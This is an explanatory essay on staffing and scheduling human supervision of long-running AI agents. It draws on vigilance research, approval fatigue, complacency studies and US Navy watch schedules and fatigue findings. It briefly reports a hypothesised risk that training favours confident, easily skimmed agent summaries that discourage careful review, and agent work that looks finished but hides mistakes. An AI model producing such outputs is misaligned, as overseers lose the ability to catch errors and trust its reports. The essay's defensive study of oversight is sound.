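# Human Shifts, Standby and Handover in the Supervision of Long-Running Autonomous Agents

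## What does continuous human supervision require?

Continuous human supervision means having someone available who can notice and stop trouble at every hour that a machine or automated process runs. Because no one person can work day and night, ships, power stations, hospitals and air traffic control centres have long split the day into shifts, kept some staff on call, and set rules for how one person hands the job to the next. Companies now have the same need when they use *long-running agents*, which are software systems that pursue a goal through many actions over hours or days without step-by-step instruction. Such an agent does not get tired, and it can write code, start experiments, move files and send messages.

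Suppose an engineer starts an agent at six in the evening to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. The job should finish around eight the next morning. The engineer watches for an hour, sees nothing odd and goes home. At ten past two, the agent misreads a naming convention and begins to delete records it has not yet copied.

Whether anyone stops it depends on who has agreed to do what. A *supervisor* is a person with the authority and the means to correct, pause or stop an autonomous system. A night guard who can see the screen but has no login is not a supervisor, and neither is a colleague who has the login but must ask permission first. A *watch* is a period in which a named person actively monitors the system; the engineer's watch lasted from six to seven. *Standby* is a period in which a person does not monitor the system but must respond to a call within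 a set time. After going home with a phone switched on, the engineer was on standby only if they had promised to answer within a set time, such as fifteen minutes; otherwise they were off duty. The repeating pattern of watch, standby and time off is the supervisor's *duty cycle*.

If a colleague takes the night shift, the two of them need a *handover*, the transfer of information, responsibility and authority from one supervisor to the next. A *takeover* is the moment a person resumes control from a system that was running by itself. To take over well, the person needs *situation awareness*, an understanding of what the system is doing, what that means and what it will probably do next. The sleeping engineer has no situation awareness, and a colleague at the screen may have lost it after hours of uneventful logs because of the *vigilance decrement*, the decline in people's ability to detect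 rare signals the longer they keep watch.

*Coverage* is the share of running time in which a capable supervisor is on watch or within reach. *Latency* is the time from the start of a problem to an effective human intervention. *Exposure* is the number of actions the system takes from the start of a problem until someone or something stops it. The *safe default* is what the system does when no supervisor answers. The database agent might pause, for example, but if nobody has chosen a safe default, it keeps deleting.

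### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

The engineer could have overseen the night's work without staying up, for example by requiring the agent to stop and wait for approval before each deletion. No deletion happens while the engineer sleeps, so a slow reply hardly affects the safety of actions that need approval. But if the first request comes at half past seven in the evening and the answer comes at eight the next morning, the agent sits idle all night. People may then be tempted to loosen the approval rules or approve requests in bulk, and a person who approves four hundred requests in an hour is not examining them. Reviewing actions one at a time can also miss a run that goes wrong through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

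Under monitoring, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person follows what it does, either directly or through an alarm that alerts them. Because the agent will continue even if nobody is there to respond, someone must be available whenever it is running, which requires a roster. Any delay in the person's response gives the agent that much more time to act.

Software can do part of that work. In OpenAI's study of how its own researchers use agents, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but in only 35 percent of assignments to launch them. A 79 percent success rate is good for an assistant but poor for an agent monitoring alone. The rate is based on completed assignments rather than alarms, so it doesn't show how many real faults the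 agents would miss.

Reviewing logs after a run requires nobody on duty at night, but it can't stop anything the agent does. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that shows how long such a review can take. A team based at Princeton gave agents six days of running time and thousands of dollars in computing credits to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The team then spent more than a hundred hours on the logs and found that the agents had dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. The test was designed to leave the agents alone, but a supervisor could have seen the trouble on day one, while the reviewers saw it only after the runs had ended. Their review took at least 20 minutes for every hour of running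 time, though they were reading for research and were more thorough than most teams would be.

Skipping review is also unsafe, even after a quiet night. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that OpenAI's agents can turn in assignments that look finished but contain mistakes that take a person substantial work to correct. A sensible team would probably require approval for deletions and payments, monitor everything else, and review the work in the morning. The number of people who must be awake or reachable overnight depends almost entirely on the monitoring.

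### How many people one post takes

A *post* is a position that somebody must always fill. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 40 of them, so one post needs about 4.2 employees, before allowing for leave, illness and training. A four-crew rota covers the 168 hours exactly if each crew averages 42 hours a week, but it also makes no allowance for these absences.

The US Navy plans with a more honest number. Epps, Floyd and Roth (2014), in *An Analysis of Alternative Shore Activity Personnel Execution to Improve Productive Work*, set out its standard workweek for squadrons based on shore. It begins with 40 hours and subtracts 2.62 for leave, 1.53 for holidays, 1.47 for training and 1.00 for other service duties. That leaves 33.38 productive hours. Rounding up a little, to 34:

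168 ÷ 34 ≈ 4.9 people

Shifts also have to overlap, or the person leaving has no time to tell the person arriving what has happened. With three shifts a day and 30 minutes of overlap at each change, the post takes an extra 1.5 hours a day, which is 10.5 a week:

(168 + 10.5) ÷ 34 ≈ 5.3 people

Handover therefore adds about a third of a person to the staff each post needs. Meals and rest can add more. If each watchkeeper spends one hour in eight away from the screen and somebody has to cover for them, the 34 hours fall to just under 30 and the post needs six people. A post staffed by two people at a time needs twelve.

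The number of people needed to staff a post around the clock depends almost entirely on how many hours a week each employee is available, which varies a good deal. Soon's *How many people does one 24/7 post need?*, from a vendor of scheduling software, puts the requirement for 2026 at 4.47 employees in the United States and 6.15 in France for the same post. Dividing the 168 hours in a week by those figures gives about 38 available hours per employee in the United States and 27 in France. The US figure of 4.47 is probably too low for most employers, because the calculation uses statutory leave and US federal law guarantees no paid holiday.

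Planners can also lower the calculated crew size by assuming that each person works more hours. The U.S. Navy calculates crew sizes by dividing the weekly work-hours required by the productive workweek, and according to a U.S. Naval Institute article, it raised that workweek for ships under way from 67 hours to 70. For a hundred posts staffed around the clock, the change cuts the calculated crew by about eleven sailors, though the same posts must still be filled. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Navy had made the change without enough analysis.

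The Navy rules quoted by Epps and colleagues describe the standard workweeks as planning guidelines, not limits of human endurance. The 34 hours is therefore an estimate of how long a person is present and does not measure how alert that person is.

The five or six people must also be interchangeable. Epps and colleagues describe how the Navy tried out a smaller crew on the cruiser USS *Yorktown* from 1995. Sailors from every department qualified for one another's watch stations, until virtually everyone aboard could stand any watch. Together with automation that reduced the number of watches, this cut duty in the home port to about two 24-hour days a month. Interchangeability is harder to achieve for the database agent. It's easy to find five people with logins, but they may not all know why this agent is touching these records, and it's doubtful that anyone without that knowledge counts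 as a capable supervisor.

### Agent hours and human hours

The requirements above are for one post. Giving every agent its own post would quickly take too many people. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than total human working time. Even if the entire research staff stopped doing research and watched agents one at a time, about two thirds of the agent hours would go unwatched.

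The ratio has very likely risen since. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) gives a later OpenAI figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May. The September figure is per human workday, so the two can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The later figure comes to about 46 hours of agent running time per researcher per day, or nearly two agents running around the clock. At 5.3 people per post, watching them one-to-one would take around ten people per researcher. At peak times, two thirds of the researchers ran four or more agents at once. Either one person supervises several agents, or the agents run unwatched most of the time.

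In the six months before the September report, over half of successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention. The hours in that band are the estimated time a human would take to do the task, which OpenAI uses as a stand-in for difficulty. The agent's own running time could be forty minutes, or all night if it has to wait for an experiment to finish. The 3.1 agent-workdays measure the agent's running time, so they cannot be compared with the hours in the band.

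The intervention figure has other limits. It covers only successful tasks, relies on sorting by an AI classifier, and counts helpful hints and emergency stops alike. It does support the claim that people intervened in most successful runs on tasks of this size. An agent that runs alone overnight goes without that help. The dependence seems to be weakening. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 35 percent of tasks in this band on their own by October, up from 13 percent in March. Infobae reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that the model could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervised, and none of the tasks that Anthropic measured ran with full autonomy.

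### Full coverage, long latency

Back to the database at ten past two. Suppose the company has done everything right on paper. The engineer is on standby all night, with a phone, a login, the authority to stop the agent and a duty to respond within fifteen minutes. Coverage is 100 percent. Latency is the sum of six stages, and with invented but plausible times the night might go like this:

| Stage | What happens | Minutes | Clock at the end |
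|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A half-hourly check finds fewer records than it should | 20 | 02:30 |
| Notifying | The alert goes to the engineer's phone | 1 | 02:31 |
| Reaching the person | The engineer wakes, finds the laptop and logs in | 12 | 02:43 |
| Understanding | The engineer reads the log and works out that the deletions are errors, not a planned clean-up | 15 | 02:58 |
| Deciding | The engineer weighs a half-finished migration against further losses | 5 | 03:03 |
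| Acting | The engineer pauses the agent and confirms that the deletions have ended | 2 | 03:05 |

The engineer responded a couple of minutes faster than the target required, but the agent still deleted records for 55 minutes. At one deletion a second, it deleted the records of 3,300 customers.

The total can be reduced without changing the roster. A check every five minutes would shorten the first stage to five minutes at most. A rule that supervisors pause the agent first and investigate afterwards would remove understanding and deciding from the total, saving twenty minutes but causing some needless pauses. A safe default that halts the agent as soon as a check fails would have ended the deletions at half past two, while the engineer was still asleep. Coverage is 100 percent in all these versions, so it is a poor guide to how much damage can occur overnight. It would be 100 percent even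 with a single engineer who was always on call, if nobody checked whether that engineer was still capable after several days.

A permanent watch takes five or six people, but having a colleague awake at the screen removes, by itself, only the notifying and reaching stages, which take thirteen of the fifty-five minutes. More time could be saved in detecting and understanding the problem, but only if the colleague has followed the agent's work closely enough to see at ten past two that the deletions are wrong.

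## How long can one person watch before missing problems?

A colleague who is awake at the screen at ten past two may still fail to notice that the deletions are wrong. Psychologists have studied such failures since the Second World War, when observers in British aircraft watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. The observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more and more submarines as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory.

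### Mackworth's clock

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test Mackworth devised, in which a pointer moved around a plain dial one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report it. Shalev reports twelve skips in twenty minutes and Gizmodo reports about twelve in half an hour, so between one step in 100 and one in 150 was a skip. Some people watched for an hour, others for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

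People missed more of the skips after the first half-hour and did not recover while they kept watching, a classic example of the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews published by the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours.

Later experiments mostly agree on the timing. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signals stayed still, detection declined only slightly, and almost all of the decline came within about 35 minutes. The decline was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. How many signals people caught also depended heavily on how many they could catch at the start. If a supervisor recognises only half of an agent's bad deletions when fresh, that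 is a bigger problem than the decline over a shift.

The half-hour figure is rough. Teichner complained that none of the studies met his original standards, that most participants had hardly practised, and that researchers often averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when detection falls fastest. Performance can decline much sooner on harder tasks. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a test in which people watch a stream of pictures, most shown for 0.8 seconds, and report the few shown for 1.12 seconds. Their performance drops within three minutes.

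### Three ways to miss the same error

A watcher can miss an error because they can't tell it from normal activity, because they noticed something but didn't think it worth reporting, or because they weren't looking. Psychologists separate the first two with *signal detection theory*, which counts false alarms as well as correct reports. In this theory, the watcher gives every action a score for how suspicious it looks and reports any action that scores above a threshold. Bad actions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold, and a higher c means the watcher is more reluctant to report.

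If H is the share of bad actions that the watcher reports and F is the share of harmless actions that they report by mistake, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose that an agent takes 1,020 actions in each half-hour, of which 20 are bad. In these invented figures, the watcher catches 16 of the 20 at first and only 12 later on:

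| State of the watcher | Bad actions reported (of 20) | Harmless actions reported (of 1,000) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 16 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| More reluctant to report | 12 | 13 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Less able to tell bad from harmless | 12 | 145 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Not looking for a quarter of the time | 12 | 38 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The three later states all have a 60 percent detection rate and differ only in their false alarms. The last row is hard to interpret, because a watcher who has only looked away appears to have become both less sensitive and more reluctant to report problems.

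Researchers have disagreed for sixty years about which of these changes causes the decrement, a debate Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace in *The vigilance decrement*. In the 1960s and 1970s, most experiments pointed to growing reluctance, while sensitivity usually held steady. But in 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71.

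Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this fall is an illusion. People in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms, and if F is already close to zero, growing reluctance to report targets can lower only H. The formula then gives a lower sensitivity even if sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, they asked people to watch a series of words and report any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, they added the names of creatures without four legs as lures, which tempted people into false alarms. Judging only by responses to targets and lures, people in that group had become more reluctant to respond but no less sensitive.

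Newer methods of analysis also allow for lapses, when a person does not respond to anything. Klein and Feltmate report that applying one such method to a large existing data set replaced the evidence for lower sensitivity with evidence for lapses. They still think sensitivity may fall in some tasks, and that seems right. In Parasuraman's 1979 experiments, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. See and colleagues found losses in many other conditions too, but the conditions Parasuraman identified resemble those of reading an agent's log. Entries arrive fast, and a deletion may look wrong only to someone who remembers the migration plan.

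The right fix depends on the cause. If a supervisor has noticed something but is reluctant to act, it helps if pausing the agent on a suspicion is easy and nobody complains when the pause turns out to be needless. This won't help a supervisor who isn't looking and needs an alarm or a break.

### Depleted or bored?

One explanation for the decrement is that watching takes effort and uses up a limited supply of attention. The evidence comes mostly from experiments that made the task harder. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people monitored three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. Faster streams of events also tend to produce a steeper decline. People who had practised a detection task over several hundred trials, until it took almost no effort, showed no decline.

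The rival explanation is that people get bored and their minds wander because so little happens. Mackworth had some participants wait for a telephone message while they watched the clock. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their performance rose sharply even though they hadn't rested, which is hard to explain if their attention had been depleted. Other researchers had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though people missed plenty of signals throughout. But extra demand seems to help only up to a point. In another set of experiments, anything beyond a fairly low level of demand made performance worse and brought the decline back.

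People may also be adjusting sensibly to what they see. They start a watch expecting more signals than there are, then raise their threshold for reporting one as they learn that signals are rare. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this account. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another recent review, describes a related view in which motivation and effort, more than tired senses, make people cautious about reporting. Neither depletion nor boredom alone explains both the three displays and the telephone call. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation covers all the results and that several causes often operate together.

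The adjustment account also helps explain why people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. They varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2 to 36 percent. When targets were more common, people caught a larger share of them and raised more false alarms, as we would expect if they were more willing to report a target.

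A supervisor may catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the agent improves. Suppose that an upgrade cuts an agent's errors from 1,000 a month to 100, and that the supervisor, now seeing few errors, catches 50 percent of them instead of 80. The number of errors that slip through still falls, from 200 to 50. The company is better off, but it would be wrong to assume that the supervisor still catches 80 percent of errors.

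### When the automation usually works

Supervisors also learn to trust automation, and they check it less than they should because they have seldom had to step in. Researchers call this *complacency*. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Their participants completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while software looked for system faults. The participants were supposed to catch the faults it missed.

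The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the faults the software missed than those with varying reliability. When participants had no other task, they caught these faults very efficiently in both conditions. The complacent participants could see the faults, but they were spending their attention on steering and fuel.

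Three years later, Molloy and Parasuraman tested conditions closer to a quiet night, with the automation failing only once in a 30-minute session. Among people who were also steering and managing fuel, and among those with only a simple watching task, more caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the more complex engine display did equally well early and late, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone whose only job is to follow one agent closely.

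*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013) reports a much longer test, in which people supervised a team of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours and had to give input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average they spent almost half the time distracted. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the runner-up scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He looked away and came back at regular intervals, often enough to respond when the task required input.

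That worked because the vehicles needed help at a fairly slow pace, so someone who checked in every few minutes could keep up. The database agent deletes a record every second, so a supervisor who looks away for five minutes could return to find 300 records gone.

### How people watch AI agents

Most developers don't seem to keep this kind of watch. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used software agents daily. The developers put a lot of work into oversight before a run, when they set limits and agreed a plan with the agent, and afterwards, when they reviewed its code. They rarely monitored the agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. When they did catch trouble during a run, the clue was often indirect, such as an unusually long running time.

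Their reviews relied on shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent, and one had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. Some were stricter, and one said he read and approved every line of serious work. But several found that agent-written code was harder to review than their own, and that each correction meant reviewing everything again.

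The developers had a reason for these shortcuts. They mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could simply wait for the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complex runs need separate study, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company. The interviews also can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The risk is that people will carry these habits over to agents that run all night.

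Requiring approval for each action risks *approval fatigue*, in which a supervisor who gets too many requests, such as four hundred an hour, approves them carelessly. A company can easily count approvals but can learn little about fatigue from the count. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. A careful supervisor who refuses nine of the harmful requests and nothing else approves 99.1 percent, while one who clicks "yes" every time approves 100 percent. Unless harmful requests are common, a high approval rate doesn't show whether the supervisor is checking them carefully.

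Even attentive supervisors can look in the wrong place. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate websites for a user, on pages with deceptive designs such as pre-ticked boxes. People who supervised an agent and could stop or override it helped it avoid more of these traps. But supervising also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load, and the pairs still fell for some of the designs.

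### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight gradually damages the abilities it depends on. An agent produces more plans, tool calls and results than its user can follow, and keeps asking for permission, so the user falls back on quick judgements. The agent also does the work that would have kept the user's skills sharp, so the user becomes less able to recognise a mistake. Because the agent usually succeeds, the user also has less and less reason to look for one.

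Training may also create a feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of good work, training rewards the agent even when a tired supervisor approved its work carelessly. Training may then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but have not observed it.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their faults. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools would help, but they argue that people seldom read explanations closely, that the explanations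 can be wrong, and that no interface can remove the fatigue caused by an overlong session. The third is that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones.

Decades of research into monitoring strongly support the claim that people tire during a session. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker, so "oversight degrades the overseer" is still a plausible hypothesis. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as a study that recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Supervising an agent is different from writing with an assistant, and a supervisor who spends three days a week doing the same work by hand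 may lose very little skill. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors the same group of agent supervisors catches at the start and end of a year.

### Breaks, rotation and planted errors

Mackworth's half-hour figure comes from people with little practice who watched a pointer on a blank dial. A supervisor reading an agent's log has more varied material, knows the subject and can investigate anything odd, so boredom should set in more slowly. But errors in a log are harder to judge than a skipped step of the pointer, and real ones may be weeks apart instead of minutes. The wartime radar observers had training and strong motives, and their performance still declined. The laboratory work is therefore good evidence that supervisors will miss things during a long, quiet watch, but poor evidence for any particular limit on its length. Sleep loss and the time of day make a limit even harder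 to set.

Breaks have the best support. In Mackworth's test, a half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Much shorter breaks may be enough. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people who were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes missed markedly fewer signals, and slowed down markedly less, than a group that worked straight through. Alternating half-hours requires two people on duty at a time, which would double the about five employees that a single post needs and create 48 changes of watch a day. A 30-second pause needs no extra staff, and if the agent pauses too, it does nothing unwatched during the break.

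Rotating people between tasks is a reasonable idea, but there is less evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving supervisors between different tasks, or between doing a job with an agent and doing it without one, which would also keep their skills in use. They have not tested either arrangement. The flight simulator experiments suggest that the second task should be done between watches rather than during them, because people began to miss faults when they also had to manage steering and fuel.

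A team can test whether its supervisors are catching problems by planting known mistakes, such as a request to delete records that the agent hasn't copied. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of supervisor or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might use the results to judge employees' performance.

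Planted errors might improve the supervisor's watch as well as measure it. They make bad actions more common, and people catch a larger share of targets that appear more often. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who train with frequent signals later do better even when signals are scarce. Telling supervisors immediately whether they caught a planted error also gives them feedback they wouldn't get on a quiet night, and feedback reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments. These findings come from simple laboratory tasks, so a team can't assume the same gain with an agent's log, and it should expect some extra false alarms.

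The planted request must also look like the agent's own, and the system must block it even if the supervisor approves it. If a supervisor catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 percent, so a team would need to combine results from many nights to tell whether supervisors miss more errors in the fourth hour of a watch than in the first.

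## Which shift schedules keep supervisors alert?

A supervisor who is short of sleep may miss errors even in the first minutes of a watch. The pressure to sleep builds with every hour awake, and sleep lost on earlier nights adds to it. During the day, the *body clock*, an internal rhythm of about 24 hours, promotes wakefulness and offsets much of this growing pressure, so many people feel about as alert at six in the evening as at noon. Late at night it promotes sleep instead, and alertness drops towards a low point in the hours before dawn.

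Suppose the engineer with the database got up at seven in the morning. At ten past two the next morning, they have been awake for 19 hours and their body clock is near its low point. According to US Navy policy, cited in the US Government Accountability Office's *Navy Readiness* (2021), people who have been awake for 18 hours decline rapidly to 75 percent of their normal effectiveness or less. A colleague who slept until four in the afternoon has been awake for only ten hours, but their body clock is also near its low point.

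If a supervisor has slept five hours a night all week, one long sleep may not restore their alertness. Shattuck and Matsangas (2014), in *Work and Rest Patterns and Psychomotor Vigilance Performance of Crewmembers*, cite research in which people's alertness did not quickly return to normal even after their sleep did. They also cite a finding that workplace accidents are about 30 percent more likely on night shifts than on morning shifts, though accident rates are only a rough guide to how many errors a person reading logs would miss.

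### When the cycle doesn't fit the day

Navies describe a watch schedule by its hours on and off. On a 3/9 schedule, a sailor stands watch for three hours and then has nine hours off. This 12-hour cycle fits exactly twice into a day, so a sailor who stands watch from midnight to three also stands watch from noon to three, every day, and can sleep at the same time each day.

A 5/15 schedule repeats every 20 hours, so each watch starts four hours earlier in the day than the last. A sailor who starts at midnight on Monday starts again at 8 p.m. that evening, then at 4 p.m. on Tuesday, noon on Wednesday, 8 a.m. on Thursday and 4 a.m. on Friday. The sailor's sleep times have to shift too, faster than the body clock can adjust. Shattuck and Matsangas report that people need at least a week to adjust to working at night, and 12 days or more in some studies. Sailors on a 5/15 are therefore sleepy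 during some watches and unable to sleep during some rest periods.

Researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School compared the 5/15 and 3/9 schedules aboard the destroyer USS *Jason Dunham*, where the same sailors worked both. Their reaction times were more consistent on the 3/9. They also slept more on it, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### Two crews or four

A schedule can repeat at the same times every day and still leave too little time for sleep. In late 2012, Shattuck and Matsangas compared 41 sailors on the *Dunham* who worked a 3/9 schedule with 11 who worked a 6/6. Both schedules repeat daily, but a 3/9 divides the watch among four crews and a 6/6 between two, so sailors on the 6/6 stand watch for 12 hours a day instead of six.

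The sailors wore wrist monitors that estimate sleep from movement, and they logged their activities in half-hour blocks. The researchers also asked them to take a three-minute reaction test before and after each watch. In the test, the word "PUSH" appeared after a wait of two to ten seconds, and the sailors pressed a button each time they saw it.

| Average result | 3/9 (41 sailors) | 6/6 (11 sailors) |
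|---|---|---|
| Sleep per day, including naps on watch | 6.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Separate sleeps per day | 1.95 | 2.39 |
| Sailors who napped on watch | 10 | 5 |
| Reaction time | 323 ms | 372 ms |
| Responses that took half a second or longer | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Spread between sailors in that percentage (standard deviation) | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Time on watch per week | 49 hours | 90 hours |
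| All time on duty per week | 85 hours | 105 hours |

Sailors on the 3/9 schedule slept 34 minutes more a day than those on the 6/6. The gap grows to 46 minutes if we count only sleep outside the watch, because sailors on the 6/6 made up some of their lost sleep while on watch. None of the 15 sailors who napped on watch recorded it in the log. A company that calculates coverage from its roster would count someone napping on shift as a capable supervisor, and it probably couldn't discover the naps by asking.

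In the reaction tests, sailors on the 6/6 schedule were slower on average and had more *lapses* (very slow responses), but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 11 people in one group, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

The clearer difference was in variability, which Shattuck and Matsangas report was significantly larger on the 6/6 for 11 of 13 measures, although only nine fall below the usual 5 percent threshold in their detailed results. Many of the 13 also count the same lapses with different cut-offs. The researchers link the variability to fatigue, which makes a person's attention fluctuate. But they averaged each sailor's results before comparing the groups, so the figures describe differences between sailors. Some people on the 6/6 coped well and others did badly, and two or three very tired sailors could account for much of the spread. Even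 so, a team that looks only at its average performance could overlook the supervisor who is missing the most.

The study has other limits. The sailors were volunteers, and the researchers did not assign them to schedules at random. All 11 on the 6/6 came from the Operations department, while those on the 3/9 came from several departments. The 6/6 group also worked 20 more hours a week. The study still gives good reason to think two crews are too few, but it can't show that three-hour watches are better than six-hour ones. The ship's volunteers, asked to compare seven schedules, rated the 6/6 worst and the 3/9 and 6/18 best. The 6/18 also has six-hour watches, but only one a day.

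### Seven hours of sleep at the wrong times

A schedule can also allow enough total sleep but time it poorly. Shattuck, Matsangas and Powley studied 77 sailors in the reactor department of the aircraft carrier USS *Nimitz*, who worked five hours on and ten off. They slept about seven hours a day, more than either group on the *Dunham*. But their watches fell at different times each day, and they had waking periods of about 20 and 22 hours, compared with about 17 for someone who sleeps seven hours every night.

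Researchers also compared sailors on the 5/10 with others on the *Nimitz* who worked a 3/9. Those on the 3/9 reacted 13 percent faster and made a third fewer errors, according to Navy Times' *Navy experts call for more sleep for ship crews* (2015). Wrist monitors on the *Nimitz* recorded about 6.7 hours of sleep a day on the 3/9 and 6.9 on the 5/10, so longer sleep can't explain the better results. The regular hours probably helped, but sailors on the 3/9 also stood watch for six hours a day instead of eight, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

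### What changed after the 2017 collisions

The Navy had recommended watches at fixed times since 2013, but it did little else to manage fatigue until two destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017. Seven sailors died on USS *Fitzgerald* in June and ten on USS *John S. McCain* in August.

The *McCain* used a rotating schedule. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) reports that the 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24. The lee helmsman, who controls the engines' thrust, had not slept the night before. In a crowded waterway, while moving thrust control to another console, the crew came to believe they had lost steering. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that fatigue had impaired the crew's situation awareness and response. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* describes a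 team so absorbed in the problem inside the ship that it lost track of what was happening outside.

Fatigue was only one cause. The NTSB also criticised the design of the controls, the crew's training and the procedures for transferring steering and thrust. In the *Fitzgerald* case, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the bridge team's failure to act early to avoid the other ship, and listed the Navy's poor oversight of fatigue among several contributing factors. A better schedule might have helped both crews, but we can't tell from the investigations whether it would have prevented either collision.

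In November 2017 the Navy directed its surface ships to adopt *circadian watchbills*, schedules on which sailors work and sleep at the same times each day. It also recommended at least seven hours of sleep, workdays of no more than 12 hours and continuous shifts of no more than eight. Accounts differ on whether the schedules were required. Professional Mariner quotes the NTSB as saying that the Navy had "mandated" them, while Navy Times reports that the NTSB found they were not required. In December 2020 the Navy told ships to follow all its fatigue guidelines and raised the sleep minimum to seven and a half hours, but dropped the eight-hour limit on shifts.

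Crews still slept too little after ships adopted circadian watchbills. From its 2020 survey, GAO estimates that nearly 90 percent of officers worked such a schedule on their latest deployment, most commonly the 3/9, but only 14 percent got seven hours of sleep or more, and 67 percent got five or less. The estimates rely on the recollections of 143 officers and have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. A Navy survey with more than 10,000 responses found similarly short sleep, averaging 5.4 hours.

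Sailors filled their time off watch with other work. About 88 percent of the officers had workdays longer than the recommended 12 hours, and in the Navy's own survey the main obstacles to sleep were workload, meetings and drills. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) reports that the average sailor slept for 5.25 hours a day and had only 6.26 hours available for sleep, more than an hour short of the Navy's standard.

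Ships were also short of enlisted crew. The average shortfall grew from 8 percent of required positions in 2016 to 15 percent in 2020, partly because the Navy had raised its estimate of how many sailors its ships needed. By 2023 the average ship had 14 more sailors than in the summer of 2017, according to Military Times' *Watchdog surface fleet sailors still not getting enough sleep* (2023). Engineering and combat systems departments, which had the greatest shortages of qualified sailors, still had more trouble managing fatigue than other departments.

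The aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* collided with a merchant ship near Egypt in February 2025. Navy investigators listed fatigue among the factors, and Military Times' *Navy report on Truman crash cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors* says deck watchstanders reported getting two to four hours of sleep. According to the January 2026 updates to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), the Navy has put one office in charge of fatigue but doesn't expect to decide how to fund and carry out a solution until September 2027.

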